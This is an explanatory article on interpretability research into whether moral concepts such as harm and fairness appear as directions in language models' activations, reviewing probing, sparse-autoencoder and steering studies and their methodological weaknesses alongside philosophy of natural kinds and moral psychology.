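# Moral concepts in neural networks, and whether they are natural abstractions

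## What does it mean to find a moral concept in a neural network, and why ask whether it is natural?

Large language models are the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. As they learn from human writing, they form internal representations of many things people write about, including moral concepts such as harm, fairness and loyalty. Suppose that such a model processes the sentence "The nurse ignored the patient's cries." A second, far simpler program receives only the numbers the model computed while processing the sentence, not the sentence itself, and outputs the label "harm". Researchers have built many such programs. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six of them on small open language models, one for each of six moral concerns, and each distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones almost without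 error.

These results don't directly show that the network has the concept of harm. Nor does it follow directly that any capable learner would discover the concept, even though separately built networks give similar results. To understand why, we need some idea of what the numbers are.

### What a language model computes

In its main phase of training, a language model's only task is to take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For example, "dog" and "cat" are both likely after "The best pet is a" (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). The training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, so that it would give that token a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over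 trillions of tokens.

This doesn't require anyone to label sentences as harmful or unfair. If the model forms something like a concept of harm, it does so because the distinction helps it predict text. For example, words such as "complaint" and "cruel" become more likely after a sentence about a neglected patient. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the model will not learn a distinction that never improves its predictions.

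The calculation runs through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and puts out a new list of the same length. At the start, the list for a word contains no information about the words around it. Later layers add that information, so the list for "bank" in a sentence about money becomes different from the list for "bank" in a sentence about a river. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token.

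Researchers call these lists activations. OLMo-2 1B, the smallest model Reblitz-Richardson studied, has 16 layers, and each produces 2,048 numbers per token. A larger model in the study has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each. To get one list for a sentence, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the lists of all its tokens. With OLMo-2 1B, a program that labels the nurse sentence would therefore have 2,048 numbers to work with at any one layer, and a person looking at them one by one would learn very little.

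### Concepts as directions

Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, 2,048 numbers specify a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, where the same geometry applies. A direction is a line through this space along which some concept varies. If harm has a direction, sentences about harm lie further along it than otherwise similar sentences unrelated to harm.

Measuring a position along a direction takes only multiplication and addition. Write the activation as h and the direction as w, a list of equal length n. The score is then:

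score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

In a toy network with three numbers per layer, the harm direction might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the nurse sentence produces the activation (2, −1, 4), its score is 1.2 + 0 + 3.2 = 4.4. If "The nurse checked the patient's chart" produces (1, 3, −0.5), its score is 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. A linear probe, the simple program in the opening example, computes a weighted sum like these and compares it with a cut-off, which could be 2 here. Training searches for the weights and cut-off that best separate a set of labelled examples.

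For many concepts, according to Beckmann and Queloz, a text's score (its position along the direction) reflects how strongly the text evokes the concept. The score tracks how much of the thing there is for only some concepts. A high score for harm therefore need not mean that the harm is severe.

The idea that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known support comes from the lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that this support is uneven. One set of these lists solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept they use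 as a direction, is false, since some language models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that networks represent some concepts this way, is hard to refute, so we learn little from it about any particular concept. Evidence that one model represents gender as a direction doesn't show that it represents harm that way, or that another model represents gender that way.

The survey also describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers looked for the state of the board in the network's activations. Probes for "white piece" and "black piece" were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The network did represent the board, but the researchers had started with the wrong pair of concepts. "Harm" and "fairness" are also labels that people bring to the network, and a network could divide up the moral domain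 differently.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers who report finding a moral concept in a neural network may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that they can decode the concept from the network, that the network uses it, that other networks share it, or that it refers to something real.

Decoding is the most modest standard, requiring only that some probe recovers the concept from the activations. Reblitz-Richardson's six probes on OLMo-2 1B all reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, but each was tested on only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. A probe can also succeed by detecting a single loaded word. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, a companion paper (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), describes sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted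 the woman", which a probe could separate by picking up only the word "betrayed". The paper therefore adds pairs in which the moral difference depends on the rest of the sentence, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother and lying to them to humiliate him.

A network uses a concept when the activations that carry it affect the output. A concept can be decoded from activations that have no such effect, so researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses it. Beckmann and Queloz recount how researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered that it was the bridge. For moral concepts, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that steering, which means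 adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, shifts moral outputs in predictable ways. Reblitz-Richardson ran similar checks but calls them preliminary. They included no comparison with random directions, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in any direction.

Separately trained networks share a concept when they represent it in similar ways. Yu and colleagues studied 14 models from four families, built by Western and Chinese developers, and found moral concepts arranged in broadly similar ways. But the 14 models are seven networks, each studied before and after further training to follow instructions, so there are fewer than 14 independent cases. All seven also learned from very large collections of human writing, which presumably overlap a good deal. The similarity could therefore come from the world that the writing describes, or just from the writing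 itself.

Measurements on a neural network can't show by themselves whether a concept picks out something real, because that depends on what the world is like. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) notes that chemists regarded "phlogisticated air" as a kind of thing until Lavoisier's revolution in the late eighteenth century. They shared the concept and reasoned with it, but there was no such kind. A language model trained on their papers would very likely have formed the concept too, and so would a second model trained on the same papers.

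The sections that follow take the four claims in this order.

### The moral foundations

Much of the evidence uses the vocabulary of moral foundations theory, the view in psychology that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns. The usual list has five, and some versions add liberty as a sixth. Psychologists often test people's sensitivity to each concern with one-sentence scenes in which somebody violates that concern and, ideally, no other. The scenes below paraphrase items from *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study in which participants rated how wrong each act was.

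| Foundation | Its violation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | A zoo trainer jabs a dolphin so that it will perform for customers |
| Fairness | Cheating | A boy jumps the queue because a friend of his works there |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | An ambassador jokes abroad about how stupid people are back home |
| Authority | Subversion | An employee undermines her boss's every idea in company |
| Sanctity | Degradation | A morgue worker eats pizza off a corpse |
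| Liberty | Oppression | A man forbids his wife any clothing he has not approved |

The nurse who ignores a patient belongs mainly under care, but one could also call the case a failure of duty, and many real situations fit more than one heading. Yu and colleagues built their directions from such scenes, using the five-part list. Reblitz-Richardson covered all six foundations with sentence pairs that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had generated from hand-written examples, and used 30 of the psychologists' scenes as a check. Researchers can use the list without accepting the theory. Some psychologists instead hold that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm.

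### Natural kinds

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of the people doing the grouping. Gold is a clear case. Every sample shares an atomic structure, which uniquely identifies a chemical element, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can therefore predict the melting point of the next.

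"Things on my desk" is clearly not a natural category. A mug, a stapler and an unpaid bill share a location and little else, and learning that the stapler is made of steel doesn't help us predict anything about the mug. Daly (2011), in *Natural kinds*, makes the same point with the contents of dustbins, which have no unifying feature.

Some groupings are neither arbitrary nor natural, and these may matter most for morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "culinary vegetables" as an example. Cooks agree fairly well on what counts as a vegetable and find the category useful, and any network trained on recipes would presumably learn it. But their agreement reflects how people use plants, and botanists don't need the category. Moral concepts could be like this, or they could be like jade, a single name for two distinct minerals.

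Gold may be too strict a standard, however. Biological species have less sharp boundaries than elements, and philosophers dispute whether species are natural kinds. Social categories are even harder to classify, because people's practices help determine what belongs to them and also change in response to them. Some philosophers accept many overlapping ways of dividing up the world, each based on real similarities. By that looser standard, a moral concept could be natural without a defining property like gold's atomic number.

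If harm or goodness is a natural grouping, what a system learns from familiar examples is more likely to extend correctly to unfamiliar ones, and a system with a very different history might group things the same way. This is close to the idea of a natural abstraction, a high-level summary of the world that many different learning systems would arrive at. If goodness is natural in this sense, it is also more plausible to give an AI system its own concept of goodness as its goal. If the concept is closer to "culinary vegetable", it may match human usage only while the system keeps learning from human usage.

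### Four views of what moral judgments are about

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a moral judgment true. Moral realism holds that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) calls such facts "objective" and "mind-independent". For a realist, ignoring the patient could be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Response-dependence holds that to be good is to tend to draw a certain response from certain beings under certain conditions, much as to be funny is to tend to amuse people. Whether the nurse acted badly then depends on how the relevant observers would respond if, for instance, they were calm and well informed. Constructivism holds that moral truths are whatever follows from the standpoint or procedure of agents who value or reason. On this view, the nurse acted wrongly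 if a rule against such neglect follows from what those agents value or how they must reason. Expressivism holds that moral judgments express attitudes or plans and do not primarily describe facts. Someone who says that the nurse acted wrongly is mainly condemning the neglect or ruling it out as a way to behave.

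## How are moral concepts found inside language models, and how good is the evidence?

Most searches for a moral concept in a language model begin with two sets of sentences, one that involves the concept and one that doesn't. Researchers run both sets through the model, record the activations and look for a direction that separates the two sets. They can then score new texts along that direction, or shift the model's activations along it and see how the output changes. The calculations are short, but it is much harder to show that the direction represents the moral concept and not something else that differs between the two sets.

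### Four methods

The simplest method subtracts one average from another. Call the sentences that involve the concept A and the comparison sentences B. Then:

d = (average activation of A) − (average activation of B)

v = d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, so v points the same way as d but has length 1.

In a toy layer with two numbers, two sentences about harm might produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average to (5, 6). Two neutral sentences might produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). Dividing the difference between the averages, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence with the activation (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The harm average scores 7.8 and the neutral average 2.8, so the halfway point is 5.3 and the new sentence falls on the harm side.

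The direction v reflects every average difference between the two sets, because the calculation doesn't use what the sentences mean. If the harm sentences also contain more violent verbs, v partly represents violent verbs.

Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, finds its weights by trial and correction. For an activation h, the probe computes a probability:

P(harm) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

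Here w·h is the probe's weighted sum, b sets the cut-off, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −5.3, the new sentence gets σ(1.1), or about 0.75. The trained weights usually differ from the difference of means, because training favours combinations of numbers that separate the sets reliably, but they still define a direction. Reblitz-Richardson obtained 96 such directions from OLMo-2 1B, one per foundation at each layer, and rescaled each to length 1.

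With both of these methods the researcher chooses the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation from a few items on a very long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each d is one feature's fixed direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. For any token, nearly all the f's are zero. One autoencoder that Yu and colleagues used had about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active at a time. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

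Steering along v is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Adding αv to an activation changes its score by α, since v has length 1. In the toy layer, α = 2 moves (4, 5) to (5.2, 6.6), which scores 8.4. With α = −2, (4, 5) moves to (2.8, 3.4), which scores 4.4 and falls on the neutral side. The model then continues from the altered activation.

### From one moral direction to several

Work of this kind needs many labelled moral examples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) supplied over 130,000 in a dataset called ETHICS. Its five parts cover justice, virtue, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (here, how pleasant a situation is) and commonsense morality. Paid workers wrote many of the scenarios, often in pairs that differ by a few words. Other workers labelled them again, and the researchers removed those on which people disagreed. The dataset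 therefore contains cases that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain judged to be clear, and no real dilemmas. The paper used ETHICS to test what models predict and didn't examine their activations.

Soon after, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) published the first study to report a moral direction inside a modern language model, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They studied BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. They turned verbs such as "steal" and "help" into questions ("Should I steal?") and computed a list of numbers for each. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. That direction ran from things one shouldn't do to things one should.

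The researchers compared the direction's scores with yes-or-no answers from 29 students and from 234 people recruited online. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The direction also picked the better of two ETHICS statements 84% of the time, without any training on that dataset. Some individual scores are less reassuring. The scores below run from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right).

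| Phrase | BERT's direction | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harming animals | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

"Killing time" shows that the direction doesn't simply respond to the word "killing". "Eating meat" is harder to excuse.

The results also depended on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues had chosen verbs that earlier work had placed at the positive end, the negative end and in between. Their direction accounted for about 26% of the variation among these verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, this fell to about 15%, and the correlation with human answers was moderate at best. So BERT's representations did contain something close to a scale of approval, but the researchers needed to know roughly what they were looking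 for. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) applied the same method to multilingual models, partly because the models' word predictions seemed a poor guide to their moral associations.

Later studies moved from BERT to much larger models that generate text, and examined every layer. They searched for several moral concepts rather than the single scale Schramowski and colleagues had looked for. They also began to alter activations. Schramowski and colleagues had used their direction to make another model's writing less toxic, but they did this by having BERT score candidate words and discarding the bad ones, so their result is not evidence of how the other model works internally.

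### Five moral foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest study of this newer type, looking for the five foundations in their 14 models. They used a language model to add to the psychologists' scenes until each foundation had over 200, and human experts checked the additions. As a control, a sixth set described breaches of social convention in the same format. A direction that separates betrayal from bad manners is less likely to reflect only that somebody did something odd. The sets were also similar in length, and the moral scenes were not generally more negative on a standard word-based measure of sentiment, although this is a weak check on whether the directions reflect general unpleasantness.

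After building a direction for each foundation by difference of means, they tested the directions on posts from Reddit, an internet forum. People had labelled the posts by foundation, and none of the posts had been used to build the directions. They checked whether posts labelled "care", for example, scored higher on the care direction than non-moral posts did. This is a demanding test because a forum post looks nothing like a tidy sentence about a zoo trainer.

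Posts expressing a moral foundation scored higher on average than non-moral posts in all 35 combinations of the seven base models (the versions without instruction training) and the five foundations. The gaps were modest, however. Yu and colleagues found that the difference between the two groups' average scores was 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group. In the median base model, a randomly chosen loyalty post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For authority, the easiest foundation, the figure is 61%. The best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averages 66% across the five foundations. These results are far below the near-perfect scores of probes tested on sentences like those they were trained on.

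Even these figures are somewhat inflated. For each combination, Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the largest gap of the expected sign, and they chose that layer using the same Reddit posts. With dozens of layers to choose from, a weak direction will often appear to work well at one of them. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored below the non-moral ones at a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations. Selection can't explain everything, though, because in Qwen2.5-7B all five gaps grew steadily from the early layers to the late ones and never reversed. At least in that model, directions built from the short scenes seem to carry over to ordinary writing.

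The base models already had the directions, so instruction training didn't create them. It did change them, but its effects varied by model. The gap for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and the gap for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, while all five gaps shrank in Qwen2.5-7B. In the Llama models, training also made the directions more consistent across layers. The share of reversed layers fell from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger.

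Yu and colleagues also searched sparse autoencoders for features that point roughly the same way as each foundation's direction. They collected the web passages that activated each feature most, had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common, and asked psychologists and computer scientists to check the descriptions. Some features look right, such as one listed under care that responds to graphic accounts of extreme suffering. Others seem to be about subjects that only border on morality. One listed under authority responds to assistants and assistant job titles, with an assistant professor as the sample text, and one listed under fairness responds to the grading of evidence in scientific studies. The search found no confident match for loyalty, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited sample of passages. The labels should also be treated with caution, because the article mentions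 one feature as an example of emotional distress but its table lists the same feature under authority, as organisational management.

### What the steering results show

For the steering test, Yu and colleagues gave each model a moral questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. They calculated its average rating from the probabilities it assigned to the five numbers, rather than having it write an answer. They repeated this while adding the matching foundation's direction at seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the typical length of an activation at the layer where they added it. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings rose in nearly a straight line as the steering strength increased.

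The straight line is weak evidence on its own, because a small push in almost any direction generally changes the output of a smooth calculation in proportion. The upward slope is more informative, but Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope that met their criteria. Pushing in a random direction would presumably produce an upward slope at about half the layers, and they report no comparison with random directions for steering. The 68 successes therefore mean that nearly every combination has at least one layer where the push works as intended. The effects were also small in absolute terms. For the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, they report a slope of 1.42, so the strongest push adds about 0.28 points to a rating on the five-point scale.

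The higher ratings could also have come from a direction that made a model agree more with any statement, since that would raise its score for care too. One follow-up test helps check for this because it required some ratings to rise and others to fall. Yu and colleagues built a direction running from authority to care, then gave the models a different questionnaire about personal values. Psychologists would expect a push towards care to raise concern for others and lower attachment to tradition and conformity. The ratings moved the expected way in 76% of cases across 14 models and six measures. Two of the measures combine scores from the others, so there are fewer independent successes than this figure suggests. Answers to a single question about political views moved the expected way in only 4 of 14 models.

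General damage to the models probably doesn't explain these shifts. Yu and colleagues checked 11 of the models on a broad knowledge test, and accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points at the steering strengths used. Steering with ten autoencoder features at once also moved ratings, and in 17 of the 20 combinations they tried, it moved them more than the foundation's own direction did.

### How a probe can succeed without the concept

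A probe is itself a small learning system. When it performs well, the credit may belong to the activations or to the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell. They studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as label 17 and "run" as label 4. No linguistic knowledge helps with such a task. A probe can learn it only by memorising words one at a time. They then defined:

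selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy is almost no extra evidence about the language model, because the probe can learn nearly any labelling. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. In the model tested, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise there. These results are one reason to prefer simple probes, which most of the moral studies use.

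Selectivity isn't a perfect measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method looked the least selective of those compared when judged by a control task, but the most selective when judged by another test. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't contain information that helps with random labels.

A bigger limitation for moral concepts is that a control task can reveal that a probe has memorised its examples, but not that it has learned the wrong rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. If every harmful sentence in a dataset contains a violent verb, a probe that detects only such verbs will be highly selective without detecting harm. It would flag a sentence about a surgeon cutting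 into a patient and might well miss one about a nurse leaving a patient untreated.

Recent work suggests that probes can rely partly on surface features of the text instead of the concept they are meant to detect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a method that looked only at the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features that probes use. In a probe meant to tell positive from negative film reviews, the feature with the most weight responded to the style of film reviews and was about equally active for both kinds.

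### Five ethical frameworks in six models

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) later found a problem with their own study, *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, which tested whether models keep different approaches to ethics apart or reduce them all to one scale from good to bad. They trained logistic-regression probes on each of the five parts of ETHICS, at every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The probes did well when tested on the same part they were trained on, reaching about 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism in Llama-3.3-70B.

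They then tested each probe on the other four parts, using a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. If a model represented only good and bad, they argued, every probe should transfer about equally well. Transfer was very uneven. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on deontology classified 67% of the virtue examples correctly, while one trained on commonsense morality scored 51% on justice, about chance. The pattern also varied by model. In both Qwen models, for instance, virtue was distinct from the other frameworks. Xu and colleagues concluded that the frameworks have distinct but overlapping representations.

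This may not follow, because the five parts of ETHICS are different tasks and the prompts used a different question for each.

| Framework | Question in the prompt | What the correct answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | "Should this scenario occur?" | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable |
| Utilitarianism | "Which is preferable?" | Which of two positions holds the more pleasant scenario |
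| Virtue | "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" | Whether the trait fits, even if it is a vice |
| Justice | "Is this scenario just?" | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable |
| Commonsense | "Is this morally acceptable?" | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong |

In one example from the virtue task, someone closes a lift door on a man running towards it. The correct answer is yes if the trait given is "rude" and no if it is "polite". The act is equally bad in both cases, so a perfect detector of good and bad acts would do no better than chance on such items. It would also fail on the utilitarianism task, where the label depends on whether the better scenario comes first or second. A model with a single moral scale could therefore produce uneven transfer too. Even the partial transfer from deontology to virtue has a possible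 non-moral explanation, because both tasks involve judging whether a second piece of text fits the first.

The probes were also confident when they were wrong. A well-calibrated probe that reports 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time, but after transfer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy could exceed 40 percentage points. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the frameworks share features, which trigger confident predictions in the wrong setting. This overconfidence also limits the use of probes as monitors, because a probe's confidence is a poor indicator of whether a case is of an unfamiliar kind.

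Their last experiment connected the probes to behaviour. They took the probabilities from the deontology probe (p_d) and the utilitarianism probe (p_u) and defined the conflict between them as:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

The quantity c is a probe's confidence, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.2, the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they give 0.9 and 0.45, it is only 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, because the second probe has little confidence. Xu and colleagues selected scenarios with high and low conflict and had each model answer each scenario ten times, with considerable randomness in word choice. They then measured how much the ten answers varied.

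Answers varied more when conflict was high, with correlations of 0.36 for Mistral-7B, 0.29 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B. These account for roughly 8% to 13% of the variation in consistency, and leaving out the scenarios with middling conflict tends to make a correlation look larger. Difficulty could also explain the result, since a confusing scenario could make the probes disagree and the answers unstable without any clash between ethical views. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for this. A gap between the probes' outputs also may not be a moral disagreement, because one probe had learned to judge excuses and the other to find the position of the pleasanter scenario (see the table above).

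After submitting the article, Xu and colleagues published further checks that undercut much of their own interpretation. When they reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the originals, so the probes were relying partly on the wording of the dataset's templates. Steering the models along the probes' directions shifted their answers between "A" and "B" but did not make them more accurate, as one would expect if the directions had more to do with the task's format than with ethics. Xu and colleagues still regard the uneven transfer as a sound observation. It does describe how these probes behave, but it doesn't show that the models represent five ethical frameworks separately.

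### Reversing the meaning of a statement

One way to separate meaning from wording is to change a single word that reverses the meaning. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) does this with pairs of harmful and safe statements. In one dataset, the two statements also differ in their wording, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In another, the word "not" makes the difference. About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contain "not", so the word alone doesn't show whether a statement is harmful.

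Their probe learns without being told which statements are harmful. The researchers add "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another. Training then pushes the probe towards giving the two copies probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. If a model represents harmful and safe claims as opposites, the probe should respond to "Yes" after a safe statement much as it does to "No" after the harmful version. Sadiekh and colleagues measured how far this symmetry holds. They also calculated a contradiction index, which rises when the probe treats opposite statements alike:

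contradiction = P(safe, Yes) × P(harmful, Yes) + P(safe, No) × P(harmful, No)

Suppose the probe gives 0.92 to the safe statement with "Yes" and 0.14 to the harmful one with "Yes", and the "No" copies get the remainders, 0.08 and 0.86. The index is then about 0.20. If the probe instead gives the two "Yes" statements 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. The probes often failed to find the distinction. In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, only 28% of layers reached 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In the smaller models, fewer than 2% did. For their main result, they looked at the layers with accuracy above 62.5% and replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the shape of the sentence but removes the reversal. In the larger models, this changed the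 contradiction index by 0.32 on average, whereas switching between the reworded pairs and the "not" pairs changed it by only 0.07. The probes that worked were therefore responding to what "not" does to a sentence, or at least to something that an arbitrary string in the same place doesn't supply.

This is better evidence against a keyword explanation than high accuracy on a single dataset, but it doesn't show that the probes found harm. The method was originally meant to find what a model represents as true, and in these datasets the harmful statements are mostly false claims about groups of people, while the safe ones are mostly true or at least widely accepted. A direction for truth, or for what polite people say in public, would pass the same test. Ruling this out would require testing the probes on harmful statements that are true and harmless ones that are false.

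### What decoding, transfer and steering each establish

When a probe succeeds, something in the activations separates the two sets of texts, but we don't know what. It could be wording, subject matter, question format, truth or general unpleasantness, and ruling out each one requires its own comparison set. A larger test of the same kind or a more accurate probe won't rule them out.

Successful transfer rules out some explanations of what a direction detects. If a direction built from one-sentence scenes still works on forum posts, even modestly, it can't depend entirely on how the scenes were phrased. It could still depend on subject matter, because scenes and posts about betrayal share a vocabulary. Failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may represent two concepts separately or the two tests may have measured different things.

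Steering is the only one of the three that gives evidence about whether the model uses the direction. If pushing activations along the direction changes the output in the expected way, and a push of the same size in a random direction doesn't, the later layers must be sensitive to that direction in particular. This doesn't establish what the direction means. It also doesn't show that the model relies on the direction without steering, because steering can produce activations that ordinary text never does.

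The strongest case would combine all three. Researchers would build a direction from one kind of text and fix the layer in advance. They would show that the direction works on paraphrases and on a different kind of text, that it outperforms directions for the rival explanations, and that steering along it changes the relevant moral judgments more than it changes other answers. Yu and colleagues come closest for the moral foundations, but they chose their layers after seeing the results and didn't compare their steering with steering along random directions.

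## Which theory of moral psychology does the geometry support?

Yu and colleagues argue that because the five foundations have separate directions in a model, its geometry supports theories on which morality has several separate bases over theories that reduce it to harm. Reblitz-Richardson studied how six foundations are arranged and was more guarded. Both studies measure how close the directions are to one another, so we first need to know how close each theory predicts they should be.

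### What the theories predict

Moral foundations theory traces moral norms to several innate psychological systems, or foundations, and *Religion and Morality* calls it "avowedly pluralistic". The theory groups them into individualizing foundations (care, fairness and liberty), which protect individuals, and binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity), which hold groups together. A network that matched the theory would have several distinct directions in two clusters, with care closer to fairness than to authority.

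Its main harm-based rival is the theory of dyadic morality, which the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray developed. In this theory, people compare an act with a template that *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* quotes as "an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient", so disloyalty or impurity seems wrong to the extent that people perceive a victim. Yu and colleagues interpret the theory as predicting a single harm dimension.

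Gray's own account of harm is broader than that prediction suggests. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) discusses Brahmins in India who condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. The meal seems harmless to an outsider, but the Brahmins could see it as keeping the father's soul from the afterlife. So acts that look nothing like an assault can count as harmful, depending on what people believe.

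The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry proposes a different pluralist theory, morality-as-cooperation, in which moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. It has seven domains: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, deference, the division of disputed resources, and property. It predicts directions for bravery and property, which are not among the moral foundations, and has no separate domain for sanctity. The studies below all started from the moral foundations, so they hardly test Curry's theory.

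### How close the directions are

Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs of sentences. Each pair had one moral sentence and one neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The closeness of two directions v and w, both of length 1, is their cosine:

cos(v, w) = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With 2,048 numbers per activation, the cosine between two random directions is usually within 0.04 of zero.

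Reblitz-Richardson distinguished three possible patterns. In collapse, all six directions nearly coincide, so the network detects that something is moral but not which concern is involved. In isolation, the directions are at right angles to one another, so they share no component. In integration, they are distinct but share a component, and their arrangement reflects relationships known from moral psychology.

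At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the 15 pairs of foundations had a mean cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Every cosine was positive, from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. The averages were similar in a larger OLMo model and in one with a different architecture. Reblitz-Richardson calls this integration, although the foundations are not arranged as predicted.

To find out whether 0.26 is large, Reblitz-Richardson built comparison sets from six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (such as formal or informal style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

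| Six directions | Mean cosine | Share of first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | about 0 | 0.17 |
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.013 | 0.18 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Non-moral concepts, all compared with the same 40 neutral sentences | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The last row shows how easily a study can create a shared component by accident. If a study contrasts every concept with the same neutral sentences, any peculiarities of those sentences enter all six directions. The matched pairs largely avoid this problem, and with them the moral foundations share far more than the non-moral concepts do.

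The last column looks like further evidence but follows from the mean cosine. Suppose that k directions of length 1 all have cosine c with one another, and add them up. The sum has squared length k[1 + (k − 1)c]. Each direction has a dot product of 1 + (k − 1)c with the sum, so its squared length along the sum is:

[1 + (k − 1)c]² / (k[1 + (k − 1)c]) = [1 + (k − 1)c] / k

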